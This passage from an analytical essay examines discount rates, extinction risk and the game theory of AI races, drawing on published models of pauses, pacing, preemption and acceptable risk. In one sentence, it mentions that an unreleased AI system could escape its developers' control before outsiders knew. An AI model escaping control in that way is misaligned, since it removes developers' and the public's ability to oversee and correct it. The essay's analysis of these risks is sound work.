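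A further change matters more for climate policy. Gae and Dayaratna report that under guidance from May 2025, agencies should not consider the social cost of carbon unless a statute plainly requires it. Agencies that follow this guidance give climate damage no value, so the discount rate no longer affects how they assess it.

### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year for the chance of extinction implies a 10 per cent chance that humanity will not survive the century. The domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, which is about 0.08 per cent a year. Someone who expects a far higher risk of extinction should discount the future more, because people are less likely to be alive to receive later benefits.

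In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat the risk of extinction as a discount rate. If the yearly chance of extinction is M, the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy year *t* is (1 − M)ᵗ. People who care about their descendants discount the future less for individual risk of death, since children can replace those who die. Nothing replaces a species, so with a constant population, M is the whole discount rate in their model for a family or a society that weights all generations equally. They conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it, except for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

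That exception covers much of what people mean by preventing extinction, so it is worth working out how far it reaches. Suppose each year of human survival is worth 1, and there is no other reason to discount. With a constant hazard rate *h*, humanity survives for 1/*h* years on average. Now divide *h* into a background risk that nobody can change and a reducible risk that an investment would remove completely. The investment adds this many expected years of survival:

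| | Reducible risk of 0.1% a year | Reducible risk of 0.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Background risk of 0.1% a year** | 500 | 900 |
| **Background risk of 1% a year** | 9 | 47 |

Raising the risk that the investment removes makes the investment more valuable, while raising the background risk makes it much less valuable. The paradox therefore holds only for background risk.

The paradox can return when an investment removes only part of the risk. Halving a total risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds 500 expected years, but halving one of 2 per cent adds only 50, because so much danger remains in every later year. The paradox disappears if the danger comes only once, perhaps during the development of the first superintelligent systems. Halving a one-off risk of 10 per cent adds a twentieth of the years expected after surviving it, and halving one of 20 per cent adds a tenth.

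In a race, a rival's behaviour is part of the background risk a state faces. Suppose each of two reckless states adds 0.9 per cent a year to a natural risk of 0.1 per cent. A state that becomes careful adds 900 years to expected survival if its rival is careful too, but only 47 if its rival is reckless. If each state values the advantage from recklessness as much as 200 years of survival, the game is a stag hunt, in which each prefers to be careful only if the other is. The more a state expects its rival to be reckless, the less reason it has for restraint, even if it cares deeply about the future.

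### Growth that could speed up or reverse

A catastrophe that people survive affects the discount rate in the opposite way from extinction. Drupp and colleagues give a formula, based on work by Gollier and the economist Robert Barro, for the rate when a sudden loss of output is possible each year. With no pure time preference, η at 2 and growth of 2 per cent in normal years, it gives these rates:

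| Yearly risk | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 4.0% |
| **1% chance of losing 30% of consumption** | 2.9% |
| **1% chance of losing 50% of consumption** | 0.9% |
| **1% chance of extinction** | 5.0% |

The extinction row adds the hazard rate to the 4 per cent, which raises the discount rate. The risk of a survivable disaster lowers it, because people would be poor afterwards and need whatever an earlier generation had set aside. An analyst who calls both events "catastrophes" cannot tell whether the risk should raise or lower the rate.

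AI adds uncertainty in the other direction, since it might make future people far richer. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to the DICE model. Without AI, income per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year in 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth is 2.1 per cent, and if it resembles an industrial revolution, 4.1 per cent. They calculated the best carbon price per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2019 dollars, using four sets of views on discounting:

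| Source of δ and η | 2025, modest AI | 2025, transformative AI | 2100, modest AI | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Survey of economists** | $53 | $36 | $291 | $557 |
| **Survey of philosophers** | $55 | $37 | $301 | $558 |
| **Stern** | $118 | $76 | $463 | $874 |
| **Nordhaus** | $40 | $29 | $238 | $457 |

With the economists' values, transformative AI nearly doubles the best carbon price in 2100, because a larger economy emits more and has more to lose. But it lowers the 2025 price by about a third, because the people who would benefit from cutting emissions now will be much richer. The choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates affects the 2025 price more than the choice between the two AI futures does. Uncertainty about climate damage has a larger effect than either. With modest AI and the economists' values, two alternative damage functions gave prices of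 $29 and $599.

The model of Ye and colleagues does not include a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise growth to 4.1 per cent a year or to make consumption shrink by 1 per cent a year for a long time. With δ at 0.5 per cent and η at 1, the discount rate is 4.6 per cent in the first future and −0.5 per cent in the second. An additional loss of 100 a century from now then has a present value of 1 in the first future and 165 in the second, for an average of 83. Applying the Ramsey rule to the average growth rate would give 13.

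The Ramsey rule also assumes that the loss is too small to change how rich people are, which is false of a catastrophe that destroys 90 per cent of consumption. With the utility function U = −1/C, for which η is 2, discounting the lost money at the Ramsey rate understates the welfare loss from such a catastrophe by a factor of 10. For a 99 per cent loss, the factor is 100. The rule values every lost dollar as if people were still as rich as they would have been without the catastrophe, but most of the harm comes from the last dollars lost. To include a catastrophe in a payoff, an analyst has to compare people's welfare with and without it, and then apply pure time preference and the chance of extinction from other causes.

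## How patience changes the prospects for cooperation

The discount rate affects how much a player would give up now to prevent a distant loss. When rivals face each other year after year, it also affects whether a threat of future punishment can stop them from defecting today.

### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma every year with no fixed end. Each gets 3 a year if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both defect (P). A player who defects alone gets 5 (T), and the other gets 0. Both players use a strategy called grim trigger: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever.

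Let the discount factor *d* be the weight a player gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A player who always cooperates gets R every year, which is worth R / (1 − d) today. One who defects gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth T + dP / (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

**d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the cutoff discount factor is 0.5. This corresponds to a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, so almost anyone would be patient enough to cooperate. If the payoff for defecting alone were 20, the cutoff would be 0.89, or a discount rate of about 12 per cent a year.

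A round lasts as long as it takes the other player to notice a defection and respond. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a player gives the next round a weight of 0.5 only if it is 14 years away. Slow detection can therefore harm cooperation as much as impatience does.

Experimenters test this condition by setting a fixed chance that each round will be followed by another. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that players exploited each other significantly less when the future mattered more. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as players gained experience. In a later survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), they also found cooperation more likely when an equilibrium could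 support it. But always defecting remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are, so passing the cutoff does not guarantee cooperation.

### When the game can end before the punishment

Now suppose that each year the game has a chance *h* of ending, whatever the players do. The weight on next year's payoff falls to d(1 − h), so *d* must be at least 0.5 / (1 − h):

| Yearly chance that the game ends | Discount factor needed | Highest discount rate that allows cooperation |
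|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.50 | 100% |
| **10%** | 0.56 | 80% |
| **25%** | 0.67 | 50% |
| **40%** | 0.83 | 20% |
| **50%** | 1.00 | 0% |

Above 50 per cent, no amount of patience is enough.

The chance of a decisive victory has the same effect. Suppose a defector has a chance *v* of gaining so large a lead in the first year that its rival can never respond, and the defector then gets 5 every year. The rival punishes the defection with probability 1 − *v*, so the table applies with *v* in place of *h*. If *v* is one half, only a player who does not discount the future at all would still cooperate.

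The risk of catastrophe can make cooperation harder or easier to sustain. If the risk is the same whatever the players do, it makes cooperation harder by shortening the future in which they could benefit from it. Cooperation becomes easier if defection causes the catastrophe, which then acts as a punishment. For example, if the first defection were certain to end the game and leave both players with nothing afterwards, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. More patient players have more to lose from such a catastrophe.

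The same ratio of payoffs determines how reliably cheating must be detected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed by two countries. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 from the pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer, and 1.0 from an open race. To deter cheating, inspectors must therefore have at least a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret advance in time, which is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0).

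The time available to detect cheating shrinks because both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring has to become more intensive to keep the same chance of detection, and after month 18.9 it costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The calculation also leaves out discounting before the outcome, which would make late discovery matter less to a cheater and require still more monitoring.

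### RAND's repeated race

In the one-shot RAND model, a country accelerates alone if its gain from doing so exceeds the shared harm from the added risk, *c*. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. If it does not arrive, which has probability *p*, each country receives an interim return from its progress so far. This return is C if both keep to the baseline pace, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

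The model has no separate discount factor for later rounds, so *p* determines how much the future matters. Suppose both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so. If G is the gain from accelerating alone in the one-shot game, their condition for restraint can be written as

**c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p) × G + p × (F − D)**

In the earlier example, G is 1.2 and *c* is 0.5, which makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. If the interim returns are C = 0.3, D = 0.1 and F = 0.5, restraint holds when the race has more than a 56 per cent chance (*p*) of continuing after each round. If the countries gave each round only 80 per cent of the weight of the one before, the cutoff for *p* would rise to 69 per cent. If they had to fix their pace at the start and could not respond to each other, restraint would never hold.

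Cooperation is thus hardest when both countries think AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* constant but acknowledge that AGI may become more likely with each round as the technology advances. If both countries expect *p* to fall below the cutoff in 2030, they expect to race that year whatever happens in 2029, so the threat of a future race does much less to deter them from racing in 2029. If they knew exactly which round would be the last, the same reasoning would lead them to race in every round.

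The result also depends on C being larger than D, meaning that mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration before AGI arrives. Racing might waste money on duplicated work, but it might also bring better products to market sooner. If D is larger than C, a longer race gives both countries more reason to accelerate, and repetition makes cooperation harder.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in a race of uncertain length. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no less likely to choose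 it when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They chose it more often after their rival had done so, and also tended to choose it more when they fell behind.

Players in the experiment retaliated, as grim trigger requires, but retaliation can also prolong a race. The findings on how players responded to each other come from exploratory analysis. Every pair also faced the same chance that the game would continue, so the experiment does not show what more patience would have done.

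### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

A firm in a real race can change speed at any time, and the danger depends partly on how far safety research has advanced. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both features. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

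A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard:

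- Below **(1 − g)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that cutoff and **(1 − g)α**, both are equilibria.
- Above **(1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent and *g* is one half. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so the lower cutoff is a hazard of 5 per cent a year, above which racing together is worse than pacing together.

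The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. By slowing to the pace of the threshold, the firm gives up 10 percentage points of growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. Above 10 per cent, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even though the rival does not. With a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 15 per cent, the firms' payoffs, as multiples of current yearly profit, are:

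| Yearly hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| **8%** | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| **12%** | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

The firms count only their own lost profits, so they race when the hazard is 3 per cent a year, even though this gives a 45 per cent chance of disaster within 20 years.

With a constant hazard, patience does not affect either cutoff or the effective hazard. At 8 per cent, after allowing for the chance of disaster, racing has lower expected profits than pacing at every future date, so no discount rate can make racing the better choice for the two firms together.

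Patience matters if the hazard increases with the distance above the threshold. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point for every year of racing. Expected profits from racing are then higher than those from pacing for the first ten years and lower afterwards. An impatient firm gives more weight to the first ten years, so for that firm the effective hazard is lower:

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Can pacing be an equilibrium? |
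|---|---|---|
| **12%** | 7.3% | Yes |
| **20%** | 5.3% | Yes |
| **30%** | 3.7% | No |

In this example, the effective hazard stays below 8 per cent however patient the firms are. That is under the upper cutoff, so patience makes pacing possible but never rules out a race.

### The effect of hidden progress

In the basic model, each firm sees its rival speed up and can respond at once, so a defector gains no head start. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

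With a constant hazard of 8 per cent in the example above, the expected profits of a firm that secretly races grow by 7 per cent a year until its rival finds out, compared with 5 per cent under pacing. Once both race, they grow by only 2 per cent. The gains come first and the losses later, so patience now matters even though the hazard is constant. These are the longest delays at which pacing remains an equilibrium:

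| Yearly hazard | Discount rate of 15% | Discount rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **6%** | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| **8%** | 8.2 years | 3.5 years |
| **10% or more** | Any delay | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems. The case for such reporting may be stronger than their model implies, because in the model an unreleased system creates no danger and earns no profit. A real unreleased system could escape its developers' control or speed up their research before anyone outside the company knew of it.

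More transparency does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which each firm can stop but never restart. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. But when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster detection can also tempt a firm that would otherwise have stopped at once to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster detection makes immediate stopping an equilibrium again.

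### A race in which patience makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the first player to deploy AGI ends the game. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, I the cost of the investment and S the second player's share of the prize V. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. The two payoffs are:

- **Deploying first:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
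- **Being second:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Discount rates don't affect the comparison either, because it involves no later rounds in which a player could lose the benefits of cooperation.

When π = 0.8, S = 0, I = 1, D = 20 and V = 4, the expected payoff is −1.8 for deploying first and −4 for being second. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects the system to leave it worse off. The paper calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

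The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If that outcome is worth 0, each player prefers it to deploying, which is worth −1.8, and the game is a stag hunt. The cancellation holds only for a player who is sure that its rival is about to deploy. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a player can expect its rival to return its restraint, so the size of the catastrophe and the value of the future both matter. The preemption paper itself concludes that reliable proof that a rival cannot yet deploy would remove the reason to rush.

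It also proposes sharing the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the second player 44 per cent of V would raise the value at which players rush to deploy from 1.25 to 11.25. At that level, deployment is no longer a loss for the two players combined. A player about to lose the race would have to believe the guarantee.

### Players with different patience

To apply any of these conditions, an analyst needs to know whose patience counts. Suppose the yearly payoffs are T = 10, R = 3 and P = 1, so that grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 0.78. Three people or bodies that might make the decision could have very different discount factors:

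| Decision-maker | Discount factor | Patient enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **A government that discounts at 3% a year** | 0.97 | Yes |
| **A firm whose investors require a 15% return** | 0.87 | Yes |
| **A leader who also discounts at 3%, cares only about payoffs while in office, and has a 25% chance of losing office each year** | 0.73 | No |

Market rates do not reveal these numbers. A government's bond yield reflects the return savers accept for lending to it, which is weak evidence of how much weight its leaders give to a rival's retaliation ten years from now. The firm may be more patient than the 15 per cent return suggests, because that return includes a reward for risk. It may also be less patient, if its managers expect to leave soon or fear running out of money before a rival does.

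Rivals have to guess at each other's patience too. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, show that cooperation requires each player to be patient enough and sufficiently confident that the other will cooperate. A more patient player needs less confidence because it has more to gain from a long period of cooperation. If the payoff from cooperating alone is 0, the government in the table needs to be only about 2 per cent confident that its rival is following grim trigger, while the firm needs to be about 14 per cent confident. But a rival that thinks the impatient leader makes the decisions will expect defection and defect as well.

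Beliefs about how long the game will last can matter more than any of these discount rates. If the government in the table sees a 10 per cent chance each year that AGI will arrive and end the game, it gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.87 and can still cooperate. If new forecasts raise its estimate to 30 per cent, the weight falls to 0.68 and it defects. If there were no chance of the game ending, raising its discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent would lower the weight only from 0.97 to 0.93.

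## Valuing survival, extinction and the long-run future

A player in an AI race has to compare success with extinction, and both with whatever follows if everyone holds back. If it gives extinction a value of 0, the highest risk of extinction it should accept for a chance of success is

**1 − (value of restraint / value of success)**

This is another form of the W / (W + D) cutoff from the race models, since W is how much better success is than restraint and D is how much worse extinction is than restraint. The cutoff is 50 per cent if success is twice as good as restraint, but only about 5 per cent if success is 5 per cent better.

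### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates this cutoff for a society deciding whether to adopt advanced AI. In the model, consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies.

Jones first needed a value for being alive. Estimates of the value of a statistical life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. He therefore set the utility of death at 0 and added a constant to the usual utility functions to match this figure. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the functions are:

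- **Log utility (γ = 1):** 6 + log *c*
- **γ = 2:** 7 − 1/*c*
- **γ = 3:** 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²)

The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as η does in the Ramsey rule. It has a large effect on how much a person gains from becoming very rich:

| Consumption | Today's | 2 times | 10 times | 55 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log utility** | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 | Unlimited |
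| **γ = 2** | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.98 | 7 |
| **γ = 3** | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Log utility rises without limit as consumption grows, but the other two functions are bounded. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth makes life only one-sixth better than it is today, which is too little to justify a large risk of death.

Jones then added up utility over all future years, with a combined discount of 2 per cent a year for time preference and ordinary mortality. When γ is 2, the sum is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. With log utility the sums are 350 and 550, and the cutoff is 36 per cent. These are the cutoffs Jones reports, with a γ of 1.01 in place of exact log utility:

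| | 10% growth | Immediate unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarised the cutoffs for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but only the cutoff for a γ of 3 is that low.

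Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about this parameter, which Stern set at 1 and Nordhaus at 2. In Jones's model, Stern's value would justify a risk of extinction about seven times as large as Nordhaus's would, although it justified far more caution about the climate. Economists mostly infer the parameter from choices over ordinary incomes and modest risks, so they have no direct evidence of what a 55-fold increase in consumption is worth. Jones finds log utility (a value of 1) unappealing here because it would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

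The function for γ = 2 has the same shape as the one behind the dismal theorem, but Jones counts extinction as death, with a utility of 0, so the loss is finite. Two analysts who agree on γ will therefore reach very different results if one models extinction as a 100 per cent loss of consumption and the other models it as the end of life.

The conclusion also depends on the size of the risk. In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. With log utility, society should run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should never start, even with log utility. A 2 per cent chance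 of losing a life worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, which is more than the 10 per cent that AI adds.

Poorer people should accept more risk in this model, because they have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, the first model's cutoff would be 10 per cent for a country with half the American level of consumption per person and 2.4 per cent for a country with twice the American level. If both countries put the risk at 5 per cent, the poorer one should adopt AI and the richer one should not.

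### Longer lives

In the last column of Jones's results, AI also halves the yearly chance of dying, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2, this raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but extra years do not lose value in the same way. Jones describes the reduction in mortality and the risk of extinction as in the same units, since dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths to an individual.

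Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at a healthy 20-year-old's level, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

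The 97 per cent cutoff depends on giving the last of those 1,400 years as much weight as the first. If people discount their future at 3 per cent a year, the cutoff falls to 44 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the cutoff without discounting would be 33 per cent.

Neither cutoff shows that a society should take the risk at once. Bostrom also considers delay, which gives researchers time to work on safety, though people die in the meantime. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to test. If the risk is initially high and falls slowly, the best delay can be much longer.

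Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves other perspectives to future work. A critic in an online discussion of the paper objected that living people also want their children to thrive and the world to continue. Someone who would give up 20 years of life so that their grandchildren could grow up would not accept Bostrom's cutoff, even if it is correct about their own life expectancy.

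### People not yet born

Philosophers disagree about whether the lives that extinction would prevent count as part of the loss. On one view, only the interests of existing people matter. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total welfare, so preventing a good life is a loss. On the average view, an outcome is better if the people who ever live are better off on average.

Suppose 100 billion people lived in the past, with an average of 30 good years each. Eight billion are alive now, with 40 good years behind them and 40 ahead. If humanity survives, 800 billion more will live later and have 100 good years each. Building superintelligence now would either give everyone alive another 40 good years or kill them all. Waiting until it is safe would give later generations the same lives as success today, but would come too late to help anyone alive now. The three views lead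 to these results:

| | Loss from extinction | Gain from succeeding now | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only people alive now count** | 320 billion good years | 320 billion good years | 50% |
| **Total welfare counts** | 80,320 billion good years | 320 billion good years | 0.4% |
| **Average welfare counts** | 61 good years per person | 0.35 good years per person | 0.6% |

The average view is close to the total view only because later lives in this example are much better than past ones. If later generations could expect just 30 good years each, extinction would still be a loss of 24,320 billion good years on the total view, but it would be a slight improvement on the average view, because it would raise the average from 30.4 good years to 30.7. If people in the past had averaged 20 good years instead of 30, extinction would again be a serious loss on the average view. People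 often reject the average view because they find it hard to believe that the case for preventing extinction depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

Counting future people does not always lead to more caution. In the example, future people benefit even if we wait. If restraint instead meant never building superintelligence, and success would add 40 good years to every later life too, the highest acceptable risk on the total view would rise from 0.4 to 29 per cent. In Jones's simpler model, population size cancels out because each additional person both benefits from growth and loses from extinction.

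When AI lengthens lives, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate from 1 per cent to slightly below zero. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if it halves mortality. The rise is partly because he keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. But even with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of every future life would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent on the total view.

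### The case for a vast long-run value

A long-run value function assigns a value to everything that follows a given state of the world. On the total view, that value could be enormous. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people believed the larger difference was between peace and the first war. He considered the difference between the two wars much larger, because only the second would end a history that might otherwise continue for a billion years.

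Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it could hold 10¹⁶ more human lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. If people spread into space and future minds run on computers, the estimate of possible future lives rises to 10⁵².

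From this he derives a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He does not present it as an absolute principle.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* describes humanity as a young species that has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to use that power safely. For this reason, Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six. He expects the danger to fall if humanity acquires virtues such as patience and prudence. The present would then be an unusually important time, since surviving it could secure a very long future.

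### How much depends on later risk

Growiec and Prettner's paradox, that a high background risk weakens the case for preventing extinction, also applies to these estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, makes a similar objection, using a simple model that comes from Ord. Each century of human survival has a value of *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

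**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r**

The whole future is worth only 4*v*, the value of four centuries, if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999*v* if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If an action removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survivors can expect this century and the rest of the future, together worth *v*/*r*, so the action is worth *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. This is a large value, but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

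The result changes if the danger soon passes. Suppose risk stays at 20 per cent for this century and the next, then falls to 0.1 per cent for good. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the second dangerous century and reaching a future worth 999 more. The product, 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, is about 16 centuries. Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and his own table give 16. Other assumptions produce these values for the same action, in centuries:

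| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **0.1%** | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| **0.01%** | 160 | 27 | 3.0 |

An action has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and later risk is very low. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires even stronger assumptions. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, small reductions in total risk over a long period require huge reductions in the risk per century. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century has to be below about two in a million.

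Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. People who hope for greater wisdom do not explain how humanity would become wise enough to make risk hundreds of times lower. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will eventually spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas Ord and others worry mainly about new technologies. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, while real countries would rather leave the cost to others. These objections make a rapid fall in risk uncertain but do not rule it out. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility, important for an AI race, that a superintelligent system under human control might protect humanity from other dangers.

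### Whether an effect can last

Even if humanity could survive for a very long time, a government's choice today may not affect the distant future. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) examines this problem by comparing an action with near-term benefits to one meant to change the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the first is spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would add 10,000 healthy years of life, and the second is spending the same sum on research to prevent a pandemic that could destroy humanity.

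Later events could cancel the effect of the research. Another disaster might end humanity a few centuries after the pandemic would have, or, if the pandemic had killed everyone, a new intelligent species might have replaced humanity. Tarsney includes a constant chance of such events. Suppose the research lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that eight billion people would be alive at any time. It then adds eight expected years of life for each year that its effect lasts, so the effect has to last 1,250 years to match the public health programme. If the yearly chance of a cancelling event is 0.1 per cent, the effect lasts 1,000 years on average, so the public health programme is the better choice.

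Now suppose there is a one in a million chance that civilisation becomes so stable that the effect lasts a billion years. This adds another 1,000 years to the average, and the research becomes the better choice. Tarsney similarly concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future looks robust if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

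### Tiny probabilities of vast value

When long-run values are this large, tiny changes in probability can determine the result of an expected-value calculation. Suppose a race would certainly kill a billion people but would raise the probability of a future with 10⁵² lives by one in 10³⁰. The expected gain is 10²² lives, so the billion deaths barely affect the result. But no forecaster can estimate so small a change, or even tell whether a race would raise or lower the probability. If the race lowered it by the same amount, the result would be just as strongly against racing.

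*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why this is hard to avoid. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Next he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

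Every response to these exchanges has a drawback. A person who makes all of them is reckless, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, because they give up a certain good for almost no chance of anything. A person who stops is timid, because at some point they refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Other philosophers call the reckless view fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is even better.

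The usual way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on value. Jones's bounded utility functions do not do this for humanity as a whole, because they limit how good one person's life can be but not how many people there can be. A bounded long-run value function has to limit the value of the total. If N is the number of good lives, one such function is

**V = N / (N + 10¹²)**

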